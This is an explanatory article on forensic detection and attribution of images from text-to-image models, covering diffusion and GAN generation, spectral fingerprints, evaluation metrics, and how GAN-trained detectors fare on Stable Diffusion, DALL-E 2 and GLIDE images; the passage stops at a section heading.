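# Detecting and attributing images from text-to-image models: what happened to GAN-era methods on Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2, GLIDE and their successors

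## The generators, the two tasks and the measures of success

A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture. Many of these pictures now pass for photographs, which raises two forensic problems. Detection is deciding whether an image is a real photograph or the output of a generative model, and attribution is deciding which generative model produced it. Until 2022, researchers built and tested their tools for both tasks mostly on images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the dominant kind of image generator. GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which appeared in 2021 and 2022, use a different method called diffusion. Researchers have since been studying how well the older tools work on images from these models, and what could replace the tools that fail.

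### How the generators make an image

A GAN consists of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z), usually by starting from a very small grid and enlarging it in stages. The discriminator receives real training photographs mixed with the generator's output, and gives each image a probability D of being real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))), where x is a real photograph, and adjusting the generator to lower it. After training, only the generator is needed, and it makes an image in a single pass. ProGAN and StyleGAN are the GANs that appear most often in the forensic literature. A trained copy of either typically produces one kind of picture, such as bedrooms or faces.

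A diffusion model learns from images that its developers have deliberately ruined. Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, set out the standard recipe. Training takes a real image x₀ and mixes in random noise ε, more of it at each step t:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, where practically nothing of the picture remains. When a_t is 0.25, for example, the picture is scaled by 0.5 and the noise by 0.87. The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and estimates the noise. Training minimises the squared difference between that estimate and the true noise ε. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of the estimated noise, feeds the result back into the network, and repeats this for anything from a few dozen to a thousand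 steps. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives an encoded caption at every step, which steers the picture towards the description.

Adding and removing noise directly on pixels takes a lot of computation, because a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers and the network has to process all of them at each step. Latent diffusion avoids most of this computation with an autoencoder, a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses an image into a small grid of numbers (the latent code) and a decoder that turns such a grid back into pixels. The noising and denoising happen on the grid, and the decoder runs once at the end. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, the grid measures 64 by 64 with four numbers per cell, 48 times fewer numbers than the pixel version. Ricker and colleagues note that the autoencoder in latent diffusion goes through adversarial training,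 meaning that a discriminator helps to shape it. The decoder that produces Stable Diffusion's pixels therefore has something in common with a GAN, although the diffusion process that determines what the picture shows does not.

GLIDE and DALL-E 2 instead produce pixels directly. OpenAI researchers published GLIDE in December 2021. It uses one diffusion model to generate a 64-by-64-pixel image and a second to enlarge it to 256 by 256. OpenAI followed it with DALL-E 2 in April 2022. DALL-E 2 first converts the caption into a numerical summary of a matching image, using CLIP, an image and text encoder that OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. A diffusion model then generates a 64-by-64 image from that summary, and two more enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side.

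Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 with downloadable code and weights, which made it convenient for forensic research because anyone could generate as many fakes as an experiment needed. Many experiments also include two related models: ADM, a 2021 diffusion model that works on pixels, and Latent Diffusion, the direct predecessor of Stable Diffusion.

The subject matter of generated images changed along with the generating principle. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Detection of Synthetic Images Generated by Diffusion Models* that a text prompt lets the user ask for a practically unlimited range of scenes. A detector whose fake training images all came from GANs (a GAN-trained detector) must therefore classify unfamiliar content from an unfamiliar generating process when it is given an image from DALL-E 2.

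By late 2026 these three models are old. When Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, assembled a test set of recent generators, they included OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana Pro, FLUX.2 Klein from the German company Black Forest Labs, and Midjourney v7. All four makers have since released something newer:

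- GPT-Image-2 dates from April 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026). Its successor, GPT-Image-2.5, arrived in September with OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), which puts output from the company's image tools at more than 3 billion pictures a week.
- Google released Nano Banana Pro in November 2025 and the faster Nano Banana 2 in February 2026, as Raisinghani (2026), in *Nano Banana 2*, recounts.
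- Midjourney has replaced v7 with V8.1 as its default model, and Crosley (2026), in *Midjourney V8 Prompting*, dates the next change of default, to V8.2, to 24 July 2026.
- The FLUX line moved on with the open-weights model in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), released in October, and then with Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) on 3 December.

Public information only partly shows how closely the newer systems resemble Stable Diffusion internally. TestingCatalog's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX.2 image models* describes FLUX.2 as a latent flow matching model. Flow matching is closely related to diffusion, and the network learns the direction that leads from noise to image. "Latent" means that a decoder produces the final pixels, as in Stable Diffusion. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers GPT-Image-2.5's training data and safety filters but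 not its architecture, so anyone studying that model's traces has to work from its images.

### Detection and attribution

A detector takes an image and outputs a score, commonly between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the image resembles the fakes in its training data. The detector labels the image fake if the score is above a threshold and real if it is below. Most published results use a threshold of 0.5. Images from an unseen generator, one that contributed no images to the detector's training, are hard to classify. This case matters in practice because new models appear every few months, so a detector in real use will constantly encounter unseen generators.

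Editing tools make it harder to label an image as real or fake. Giakoumoglou and colleagues observe that current editors, given an instruction such as changing the colour of a horse's tail, regenerate the entire image, so there is no pasted patch with a boundary to find. They count the result as fake, although a camera recorded most of what it shows. A newspaper might reasonably want to distinguish an edited photograph from a wholly generated image, which a real-or-fake score does not do.

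In closed-set attribution, the image is known to come from one of a fixed list of generators, and the attributor picks one. Open-set attribution allows for a source outside the list, so the attributor must also be able to answer "none of these". The closed-set task is easier to test but much less like an actual investigation, where nobody can guarantee that the list is complete. Results also depend on how finely the list distinguishes between generators, since telling Stable Diffusion from DALL-E 2 is a different problem from telling two successive versions of Stable Diffusion apart.

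Both tasks rely on traces that the generating process leaves by itself, including the faint shared patterns known as fingerprints. Watermarks, such as the invisible SynthID pattern, and signed metadata, such as the C2PA provenance record that OpenAI attaches to its images, are present only if whoever runs the generator chooses to add them.

### Measures of success

Accuracy at a fixed threshold is the share of test images that a detector labels correctly with the threshold set in advance. It is easy to understand, but an uneven mix of real and synthetic images can easily inflate it. Corvi and colleagues tested each generator with 1,000 synthetic images against 5,000 real ones. A detector that labelled every image as real would be right 83% of the time on that mix, despite detecting none of the synthetic images.

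Balanced accuracy removes the problem by averaging the accuracies on real and fake images, so the same useless detector gets (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. Researchers often call either quantity "accuracy". Several of the accuracies Corvi and colleagues report are almost exactly 50%, which makes sense with their mix of real and fake images only if the two classes carry equal weight.

Recall is the share of AI images that the detector labels fake, and the false-positive rate is the share of real photographs that it labels fake. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduces it, so neither rate means much without the other.

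The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. An AUC of 100% means that every fake scores higher than every real photograph, and 50% is equivalent to guessing. A value far below 50% means that the detector tends to score real images higher than fakes, which can happen with a generator it was not trained on.

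The choice of real photographs affects the AUC as much as the choice of fakes does. Giakoumoglou and colleagues therefore compute a separate AUC against each of five photograph collections and average the five, because pooling the photographs could hide poor detection on one collection.

A small invented example shows how far AUC and accuracy can drift apart. Suppose a detector scores five real photographs and five images from a new generator:

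| Image | Truth | Score | Verdict at threshold 0.5 | Verdict at threshold 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | real | 0.02 | real | real |
| 2 | real | 0.05 | real | real |
| 3 | real | 0.08 | real | real |
| 4 | real | 0.11 | real | real |
| 5 | real | 0.15 | real | real |
| 6 | fake | 0.21 | real (wrong) | fake |
| 7 | fake | 0.27 | real (wrong) | fake |
| 8 | fake | 0.33 | real (wrong) | fake |
| 9 | fake | 0.38 | real (wrong) | fake |
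| 10 | fake | 0.44 | real (wrong) | fake |

In all 25 possible pairs of a fake image and a real one, the fake has the higher score, so the AUC is 100%. But no score reaches 0.5, so at that threshold the detector labels all ten images real. It gets five right, for an accuracy of 50%, and its recall is zero. With a threshold of 0.18, the same scores give 100% accuracy.

The scores could separate the two groups, but finding the threshold of 0.18 requires some images known to come from the new generator, and a person checking one suspicious picture seldom has them. Something similar happens with real systems. Giakoumoglou and colleagues report an AUC of 90.0% for Adobe's Firefly generator, but an accuracy of 58.7% at the threshold of 0.5.

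A detector can also have a high AUC and still fail in a way that no threshold can fix. If image 5 scored 0.45 instead of 0.15, one real photograph would outrank every fake. The AUC would drop only to 80%, because 20 of the 25 pairs would still be in the right order. But a user who cannot accept any false accusations would have to set the threshold at 0.45 or above, where the detector catches no fakes.

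Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of fakes a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of real photographs. Ricker and colleagues adopted this measure because they considered the AUC too optimistic, since it reflects what a detector could achieve with the best threshold, which the user generally does not know. One of their GAN-trained detectors averaged an AUC of 91.4% on diffusion images but a recall of 25.7% at this setting.

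The measure also requires many real test photographs. With 10,000, the hundred highest-scoring ones set the threshold, but with only 100, the threshold depends on a single photograph that may be atypical, so the resulting recall is unreliable.

Even a false-positive rate of 1% is high for a large platform. If a million uploads contained 10,000 AI images and 990,000 real photographs, a detector with that rate would flag 9,900 of the photographs. With a recall of 26%, it would also flag 2,600 of the AI images, so almost four in five flagged images would be real. With a recall of 100%, about half would still be real.

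Researchers usually measure attribution by accuracy over the list of generators, and the accuracy expected from guessing depends on the length of the list. With ten equally common sources, a guess is right 10% of the time, so 50% accuracy is well above chance, although it would be no better than guessing in detection. Open-set attribution adds two errors that closed-set accuracy does not measure: giving an image from an unknown generator the name of a known one, and answering "none of these" for an image whose source is on the list. Stricter rejection reduces the first error but increases the second. Researchers can also summarise this trade-off with an AUC for separating images from known generators from those made by unknown ones.

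## Traces that generators leave in their images

A generator computes all its images with the same network layers, which leave faint regularities that don't depend on what an image shows. Forensic researchers isolate these regularities with a technique from camera identification, where small manufacturing differences across a sensor put the same weak pattern into every photograph a camera takes.

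### Estimating a fingerprint

Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, carried the camera technique over to GANs, and Corvi and colleagues applied it to diffusion models in 2022. Their version has four steps:

1. Run each image X_i through a denoising filter f. The output f(X_i) keeps the visible scene and loses most of the fine irregularities.
2. Subtract that output from the original. The difference, R_i = X_i − f(X_i), is the residual.
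3. Average the residuals of about 1,000 images, pixel by pixel.
4. Take the Fourier transform of the average, which gives the strength of the waves of each frequency in it.

The averaging assumes that each image's residual is R_i = F + W_i, where F is the fingerprint, identical in every image, and W_i is a random remainder that varies between images. Averaging N residuals leaves F unchanged and shrinks the random part by a factor of √N. If the random part is ten times as strong as the fingerprint in a single residual, it falls to about a third of the fingerprint's strength after 1,000 images. Marra and colleagues plotted the average of 2, 8, 32, 128 and 512 residuals from two GANs, one that turns oranges into apples and one that generates kitchens. The averages of the fewest residuals were mostly noise, but with more residuals both GANs' averages became stable, nearly periodic textures.

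The average also keeps anything else the images share at the same pixel positions, whether or not the generator's layers caused it. It loses a real fingerprint if someone has cropped the images by different amounts, because the patterns no longer line up.

The Fourier transform makes periodic textures easy to see. It describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a frequency in cycles per pixel, up to 1/2 along each axis. A texture that repeats every four pixels produces isolated bright points, or peaks, at multiples of 1/4.

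### Why upsampling produces regular peaks

A generator that begins with a small grid of numbers has to enlarge it, a step called upsampling. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, showed that the two most common methods of doubling the size both amount to inserting a zero after every value and then filling the gaps with a convolution. The convolution replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours.

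Inserting the zeros duplicates the spectrum. If a row of N values has the Fourier transform X(k), the transform of the zero-filled row of 2N values contains X(k) in its first half and again in its second. For example, a row of four pixels with the values 5, 3, 1, 3 has the transform 12, 4, 0, 4. The 12 is the constant part (the sum of the values), and the two 4s belong to one slow wave, which the transform lists at two mirrored positions. With zeros inserted, the row is 5, 0, 3, 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and its transform is 12, 4, 0, 4, 12, 4, 0, 4.

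An ideal enlargement would contain only the constant part and the slow wave, which now has a frequency of 1/8. Everything at 3/8 and 1/2 is an unwanted copy. How much of it remains depends on the convolution:

| Frequency (cycles per pixel) | Zeros inserted, no filter | Nearest neighbour: 5, 5, 3, 3, 1, 1, 3, 3 | Linear interpolation: 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
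| 1/8 | 4 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/8 | 4 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 1/2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Nearest-neighbour enlargement uses a fixed filter that repeats each value. The other common method, transposed convolution, uses filter weights that the network learns during training, and these are not guaranteed to suppress the spectral copies. After two doublings in a row, the copies lie 1/4 of the spectrum's width apart. Zhang and colleagues found bright blobs at those positions in the spectrum of a GAN-generated face, and a matching checkerboard texture in the image.

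The strongest copy in the example, the 12 at frequency 1/2, is a copy of the constant part. *Defects of Convolutional Decoder Networks in Frequency Representation* (2022) proves that upsampling in a network's internal layers likewise repeats the large zero-frequency component at regular intervals. This explains why the copies look like sharp points. It probably also explains why they remain after averaging across images, since the copied scene content changes with every image while the copy of the constant part stays in one place.

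Upsampling does not have to produce peaks, however. *Statistics of Deep Generated Images* (2017) replaced the transposed convolutions in a GAN with a method that inserts no zeros, and the periodic pattern disappeared. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues got smoother spectra by using larger filters and more elaborate upsampling.

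The training objective also affects these traces. Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, trained a small network to restore half-size images to full size. Transposed convolution produced far too much high-frequency content, and interpolation produced too little. When they added a penalty for deviating from the spectrum of real images, three layers of 5-by-5 filters greatly reduced the error, but three layers of 3-by-3 filters could not repair the spectrum. Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, likewise found that filters can learn to cancel the artifacts under a suitable loss, and concluded that upsampling alone cannot explain the spectral errors of generators. Ordinary training apparently penalizes these invisible patterns too weakly for the network to remove them.

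### Peaks in images from diffusion models

Diffusion models also contain upsampling layers, so we would expect similar peaks in their spectra. In 2022, Corvi and colleagues found strong peaks for all the GANs they plotted, including ProGAN, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, and clear peaks for GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion. The peaks for DALL-E 2 and ADM were much weaker, and these two later proved the hardest diffusion models for the team's GAN-trained detectors to detect.

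This division does not match the one between latent and pixel-based diffusion, since GLIDE and DALL-E 2 both produce pixels directly but only GLIDE's images have clear peaks. The details of the networks or their training must matter, and OpenAI has not published all of them for DALL-E 2.

Ricker and colleagues got a more negative result when they compared five GANs with five diffusion models, all of which generate bedrooms, so that differences in subject could not affect the comparison. They median-filtered each image, replacing every pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and subtracted the result from the original. They then averaged the spectra of these differences over 10,000 images per generator. All five GANs had marked artifacts, mostly regular grids of peaks. Four of the diffusion models, including ADM, had almost none. The fifth, Latent Diffusion, had a visible grid, but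 it was fainter than those of the GANs. Ricker and colleagues suggest that its adversarially trained autoencoder may be responsible, since the other four diffusion models have no such component.

Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, traced the positions of the peaks to the factor by which the decoder enlarges the latent grid. They compared three versions of Latent Diffusion. The peaks were at multiples of 1/4 for the two versions with a factor of 4, and at multiples of 1/8 for the version with a factor of 8.

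The same study also examined the autocorrelation of the residuals, which is the average of r(m, n) · r(m + Δm, n + Δn) over all pixels, where r is the residual and Δm and Δn are the shifts in pixels in the two directions. A texture with a period of 4 gives high values at shifts of 4, 8, 12 and so on. The autocorrelation holds the same information as the power spectrum, but some patterns are easier to see in one than in the other. In recent generators with reduced peaks, Corvi and colleagues usually still found unnatural regular patterns in the autocorrelation, and they judged none of the 15 generators to be free of artifacts.

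Some regular patterns come from the training photographs. JPEG compression processes an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a matching grid. ADM and Latent Diffusion reproduced this grid when trained on LSUN Bedroom, whose bedroom photographs were all compressed at JPEG quality 75, but versions trained on ImageNet, where the grid is barely visible, did not. A pattern with period 8 may therefore come from the training data rather than the decoder, and an ordinary compressed photograph can contain the same pattern. Conversely, strong JPEG compression after generation completely hid the original pattern in Stable Diffusion images.

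### The disagreement over latent diffusion

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, saw no peaks where the other studies did. Their spectra for the GANs StarGAN and CycleGAN contain a distinct repeating pattern. Those for ADM and Latent Diffusion lack it and resemble the spectrum of real photographs from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. The four analyses differ in several respects:

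| Analysis | Filter | Images per generator | Order of operations | Version of Latent Diffusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi and colleagues, 2022 | Denoiser proven on camera fingerprints | 1,000 | Average residuals, then transform | Not specified | Clear peaks |
| Corvi and colleagues, 2023 | Neural-network denoiser | 1,000 | Transform, then average power | ImageNet, celebrity faces, churches | Clear peaks |
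| Ricker and colleagues | Median | 10,000 | Transform, then average magnitudes | Bedrooms; also churches and faces | Visible grid |
| Ojha and colleagues | Median | 2,000 | Average residuals, then transform | Text-to-image, with LAION captions | No pattern |

No single difference in the table is enough to explain the disagreement. Ricker and colleagues also used a median filter and still saw the grid. In their 2022 analysis, Corvi and colleagues used the same order of operations as Ojha and colleagues and needed only half as many images as they had. A larger enlargement factor in the decoder does not remove the peaks either, because the version trained on churches has a factor of 8 and showed them under both kinds of filter.

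The most likely explanation is that the fingerprint was fainter and the method less sensitive. Only Ojha and colleagues used the text-to-image version. Its closest relative in the other studies is Stable Diffusion, where the choice of filter seems to have mattered a great deal. Corvi and colleagues found clear peaks in 2022 with a proper denoiser and 1,000 images, but Ricker and colleagues saw only a very subtle grid with a median filter and 10,000 images. Ojha and colleagues applied a median filter to a fifth as many images as Ricker and colleagues. This filter estimates the scene crudely and leaves more edges and texture in the residual, which can hide a weak pattern.

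On this reading, their plot shows that the peaks were too faint for their method to detect, not that they were absent. None of the four studies ran both filters on the same images, so this remains an inference. All four also judged the peaks from plots, where the colour scale can make a faint peak appear or vanish.

Ojha and colleagues use the plot to support their proposal that a GAN-trained detector checks for GAN patterns and labels everything else real. The detector could behave the same way if latent diffusion does leave peaks, but they are weaker than the training GAN's or in different places.

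### The balance of coarse and fine detail

Generators can also get the proportion of coarse to fine detail wrong. In photographs of natural scenes, power falls roughly with the square of frequency, so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. Researchers check whether generated images follow this law by averaging the spectrum over rings around its centre, which gives a curve of power against frequency called the radial spectrum.

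Corvi and colleagues did this in 2023, comparing each generator only with the photographs it had trained on. The real photographs followed the law almost perfectly. The generated images deviated from it in some frequency range, and most had less content than real photographs at intermediate frequencies. An angular version of the test, which averages over directions instead of rings, also revealed differences, especially in diagonal detail. The exception was FFHQ, a set of resized face photographs. Resizing smooths fine detail, and some generators matched these photographs well. A detector that relies on the radial spectrum could therefore confuse a resized photograph with a generated image.

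Ricker and colleagues found that four of their five GANs produced too much power at the highest frequencies. The diffusion models tended to produce too little, most noticeably ADM and two related pixel-based models, DDPM and IDDPM. Latent Diffusion again resembled the GANs, with power rising at the very highest frequencies.

ADM loses this detail in the last of its 1,000 denoising steps, when it removes too much high-frequency content along with the noise. The average spectrum of 512 images, measured at each step, was closest to that of 50,000 real photographs about ten steps before the end. Stopping there would not give a more convincing fake, because the image still contains visible noise and is no harder for a simple classifier to recognise.

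Their explanation concerns the weight that the training loss gives to each step:

L = Σ_t w(t) · E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Here ε_θ(x_t, t) is the network's estimate of the noise ε, E is an average over images and noise samples, and w(t) is the weight of step t. The steps with little noise determine the finest detail, and they are the hardest to get right because the noise is only a small part of the image. The theoretically derived loss, a bound on how probable the model makes the training data, gives these steps very large weights but is difficult to train with. Developers therefore commonly set w(t) = 1 for every step, which produces attractive images but penalizes errors in fine detail relatively little.

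The differences between models fit this explanation. DDPM's training loss weights all noise levels equally. IDDPM and ADM add the theoretical loss, multiplied by 0.001, and the spectra of their images are closer to those of real photographs. But these models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, and Ricker and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis.

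The version of ADM trained on ImageNet produced images with too much high-frequency content, whereas the version trained on bedrooms produced too little. The researchers suggest that the number of denoising steps may explain the difference, because the ImageNet samples were made with 250 steps and the bedroom samples with 1,000. In their own test on bedrooms, however, using fewer steps made the shortage worse, which is the opposite of what this explanation would require. A lack of fine detail is therefore not a dependable sign that an image came from a diffusion model.

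They also trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, on small crops from each generator's images to measure how much usable evidence the spectrum contains. With the best frequency representation for each model, it averaged 90.9% accuracy on GAN images but only 63.1% on diffusion images.

### Newer generators

Images from more recent models still have spectral peaks. In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) analysed images from generators including Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and found strong peaks in all of them, at positions that varied between generators. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux 1.1 Pro, the pattern repeats every 16 pixels.

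To test how informative the peaks are, they built a detector whose only training was choosing a threshold. It filters out an image's coarse content and averages the spectrum's strength at the points of a regular grid. They set the threshold to flag 5% of a separate set of real photographs. The results suggest that peak strength varies widely even among recent models. With the grid for a period of 16, recall was 100% on Flux 1.1 Pro and 97.4% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but only 33.4% on SDXL, an earlier Stable Diffusion model.

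The same researchers also passed real photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5, with no diffusion in between. The peaks still appeared, though more faintly than in fully generated images, so the autoencoder alone can produce them.

Mandelli and colleagues then erased the peaks from generated images. Their simple peak detector failed almost completely, but only one of the five trained detectors they tested lost around half its recall on average, so trained detectors evidently find other traces. All the images in this analysis were uncompressed, and Mandelli and colleagues expect simple JPEG compression to fool the peak detector, so the peaks would also be unreliable evidence in practice.

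Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, describe a trace that may be more durable. The radial spectrum of a real photograph falls all the way to the highest frequency, while that of a generated image turns upwards just before the end. They measured this uplift as the log power at the end of the curve minus the log power at its lowest point nearby. It appeared in images from GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models (which generate an image piece by piece), and in photographs passed through several autoencoders. The uplift is compatible with the shortage of fine detail that Ricker and colleagues found, because a curve can lie below that of real photographs and still turn upwards at the end.

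Li and colleagues attribute the uplift to activation functions, the nonlinear operations that follow the convolutions in a network. A convolution can only strengthen or weaken frequencies already present, whereas a nonlinear operation creates new ones. For example, squaring a wave cos(kt) gives ½ + ½ cos(2kt), which has twice the frequency. Repeating this over many layers can push power towards the highest frequencies.

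They tested the idea on a Stable Diffusion autoencoder. Real photographs passed through it had an uplift of 0.14, which means about 38% more power at the end of the curve than at the low point. Removing the activation functions reduced the uplift to zero, and replacing the trained weights with random ones reduced it to 0.06. Eight other autoencoders behaved similarly. The uplift therefore needs nonlinear operations and comes mostly from trained weights. The experiment is weaker evidence for the proposed chain of rising frequencies, because removing a trained network's activation functions also disrupts everything else it does.

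The uplift was still visible after JPEG compression at quality 60, at least in photographs passed through the Stable Diffusion autoencoder.

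## GAN-trained detectors tested on diffusion images

By the time Stable Diffusion appeared in 2022, researchers had detectors that recognised images from many GANs, including GANs the detectors had not been trained on. Four research groups ran these detectors on diffusion images without retraining them. In realistic settings, the detectors missed most of the diffusion images. The groups agree less about how well the detectors' scores rank fakes above photographs, which determines whether a better threshold could fix the problem.

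### How the detectors work

In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked whether a classifier trained on images from only one generator could recognise images from others. They took ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and trained it further to give each image a real-or-fake score. All the fakes came from 20 ProGAN models, each generating one category of the LSUN photograph collection, such as cats, buses or sofas. The training set contained about 18,000 fakes and as many photographs per category, for a total of 720,000 images.

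During training, the researchers blurred a random half of the images and compressed a random half as JPEGs, at quality settings from 30 to 100. In a milder version of the detector, each operation affected one image in ten. Degrading the images this way prepares the detector for images from the web. It also improved results on undamaged images from unseen GANs, presumably because it discourages the network from relying on the most fragile traces of ProGAN.

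Wang and colleagues measured this with average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged images that are fake) against recall. Like the AUC, it needs no threshold, and guessing gives 50% when half the images are fake. Blur and compression raised average precision from 72.2% to 88.2% on BigGAN and from 67.0% to 98.1% on GauGAN, which turns rough scene layouts into pictures. On SAN, a network that enlarges photographs, it fell from 93.6% to 63.9%, because only fine detail distinguishes those images from real ones and blurring removes it.

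Variety in the training images mattered more than their number. Cutting the categories from 20 to 2 lowered the mean score over 11 generators from 90.8% to 81.3%, while keeping all 20 categories but only a tenth of the images lowered it to 87.8%.

The milder version also reached 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which came out after Wang and colleagues first wrote up their work. They expected similar success with future generators, "given that they use similar underlying building blocks". Diffusion models contain convolution and upsampling layers, but they generate images by a different procedure, so it was unclear whether they were similar enough for this expectation to apply.

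Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and colleagues (2021), in *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?*, kept the network and the training images but changed the first layer. In an ordinary ResNet-50, this layer computes an output at every second pixel in each direction, or a quarter of the positions. This can destroy information about a faint pattern that repeats every few pixels, though it hardly matters for recognising objects. The modified network computes an output at every pixel. Average accuracy on GAN images rose from 80.7% to 94.4%, and accuracy on BigGAN rose from 59.2% to 93.5%. A second version, trained on fakes from StyleGAN2, did better still.

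The researchers also tested the detectors on images shrunk to half their width and height, and called the effect "catastrophic".

Three other detectors appear in the tests on diffusion images:

- Spec, from Zhang and colleagues, classifies the Fourier spectrum of an image instead of its pixels.
- PatchForensics uses only the first blocks of a network called Xception, so that each of its scores depends on a small patch of the image.
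- Mandelli, Bonettini and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting GAN-generated Images by Orthogonal Training of Multiple CNNs*, average the scores of five networks that they trained on different mixtures of subjects, generators and compression. Each network examines about 200 patches and treats the whole image as fake if even one patch looks fake.

The one-patch rule reduces missed fakes but makes false alarms more likely. If each patch of a real photograph had an independent 0.1% chance of looking fake, a network would flag 18% of photographs. The true figure would be lower because patches of one photograph resemble each other. The five-network detector reached an AUC of 99.95% on StyleGAN3, which it had not seen in training. Its training fakes include some from a score-based model, a close relative of diffusion models, so it isn't purely GAN-trained.

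### The threshold problem on GAN images

These detectors were already losing accuracy to poorly placed thresholds before anyone tried them on diffusion images. Wang and colleagues compared their detector's accuracy at the threshold from training with the best accuracy any threshold could give. The two figures were 87.1% and 96.8% on StyleGAN, and 70.2% and 81.1% on BigGAN.

In *Towards Universal GAN Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2021) found that PatchForensics had an AUC of 95.4% but an accuracy of 50.6% on high-resolution StyleGAN faces. They also plotted the Wang detector's scores and found that no single threshold separated real from fake images for every GAN.

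The Gragnaniello detector was much less affected. It averaged an AUC of 98.9% and an accuracy of 94.2% in the same test, compared with 96.3% and 79.8% for the Wang detector. So on GAN images, the best detector available worked reasonably well with one fixed threshold.

### Ranking and accuracy on text-to-image models

It could not manage with one on diffusion images. Corvi and colleagues generated their text-to-image fakes from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and took their real images from COCO, ImageNet and a smaller collection called UCID. All the detectors had trained only on ProGAN. Each cell gives the AUC followed by the accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, both in per cent:

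| Generator | Spec | PatchForensics | Wang | Gragnaniello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 74.7 / 66.8 | 85.0 / 50.8 | 65.9 / 50.9 | 92.9 / 62.1 |
| DALL-E 2 | 93.3 / 82.1 | 52.5 / 50.0 | 85.8 / 50.3 | 94.9 / 51.9 |
| GLIDE | 81.9 / 73.4 | 96.6 / 50.3 | 62.6 / 51.1 | 86.4 / 58.6 |
| Latent Diffusion | 78.5 / 72.1 | 84.3 / 51.8 | 62.5 / 51.0 | 91.5 / 58.2 |
| ADM | 53.3 / 55.1 | 87.1 / 50.4 | 56.3 / 50.6 | 57.4 / 51.2 |

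The Gragnaniello detector is good at ranking generated images above photographs for four of the five generators, but almost all of its accuracies are close to chance. If it labelled nearly every photograph correctly, its 62.1% accuracy on Stable Diffusion would mean a recall of about 24%, compared with about 17% for GLIDE and 4% for DALL-E 2.

A rough calculation suggests that much of this loss comes from the threshold. If the scores of real and fake images followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 92.9% would allow an accuracy of about 85% at the best threshold, far above the detector's 62.1%. For the Wang detector, whose AUC is 65.9%, the same calculation gives only about 61%, so it would be weak even at the best threshold.

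The comparison favoured the detectors in one respect. The fakes were PNG files straight from the generators, whereas cameras normally save photographs as JPEGs, so a detector could partly be responding to the presence or absence of compression. Corvi and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They took a large random crop from every image, real or fake, resized it to 200 by 200 pixels and compressed it at a JPEG quality between 65 and 100. The Gragnaniello detector then gave these results:

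| Generator | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 92.9% | 93.7% | 58.1% |
| DALL-E 2 | 94.9% | 64.4% | 50.0% |
| GLIDE | 86.4% | 90.0% | 51.8% |
| Latent Diffusion | 91.5% | 89.4% | 52.4% |
| ADM | 57.4% | 77.2% | 50.6% |

The detector no longer ranked DALL-E 2 images well after resizing. Either it had been responding to the difference in file format, or the resizing removed real but faint traces. The second possibility is plausible because reducing DALL-E 2's 1,024-pixel images to 200 pixels discards much more detail than reducing GLIDE's 256-pixel images. Spec's accuracy on DALL-E 2, the highest in the first test, fell from 82.1% to 62.0%.

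The AUC for ADM rose. This can happen even if the processing destroys evidence, because the processing also changes the scores of the photographs, and the AUC can rise if those scores fall.

Resizing and compression also reduce accuracy on images from unseen GANs. On StyleGAN2 images, the accuracy of the Gragnaniello detector dropped from 98.1% to 63.3%, although its AUC was still 94.8%. The thresholds of these detectors therefore fail after ordinary web processing even on GAN images, and the problem is worse on diffusion images.

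### Recall when false alarms must be rare

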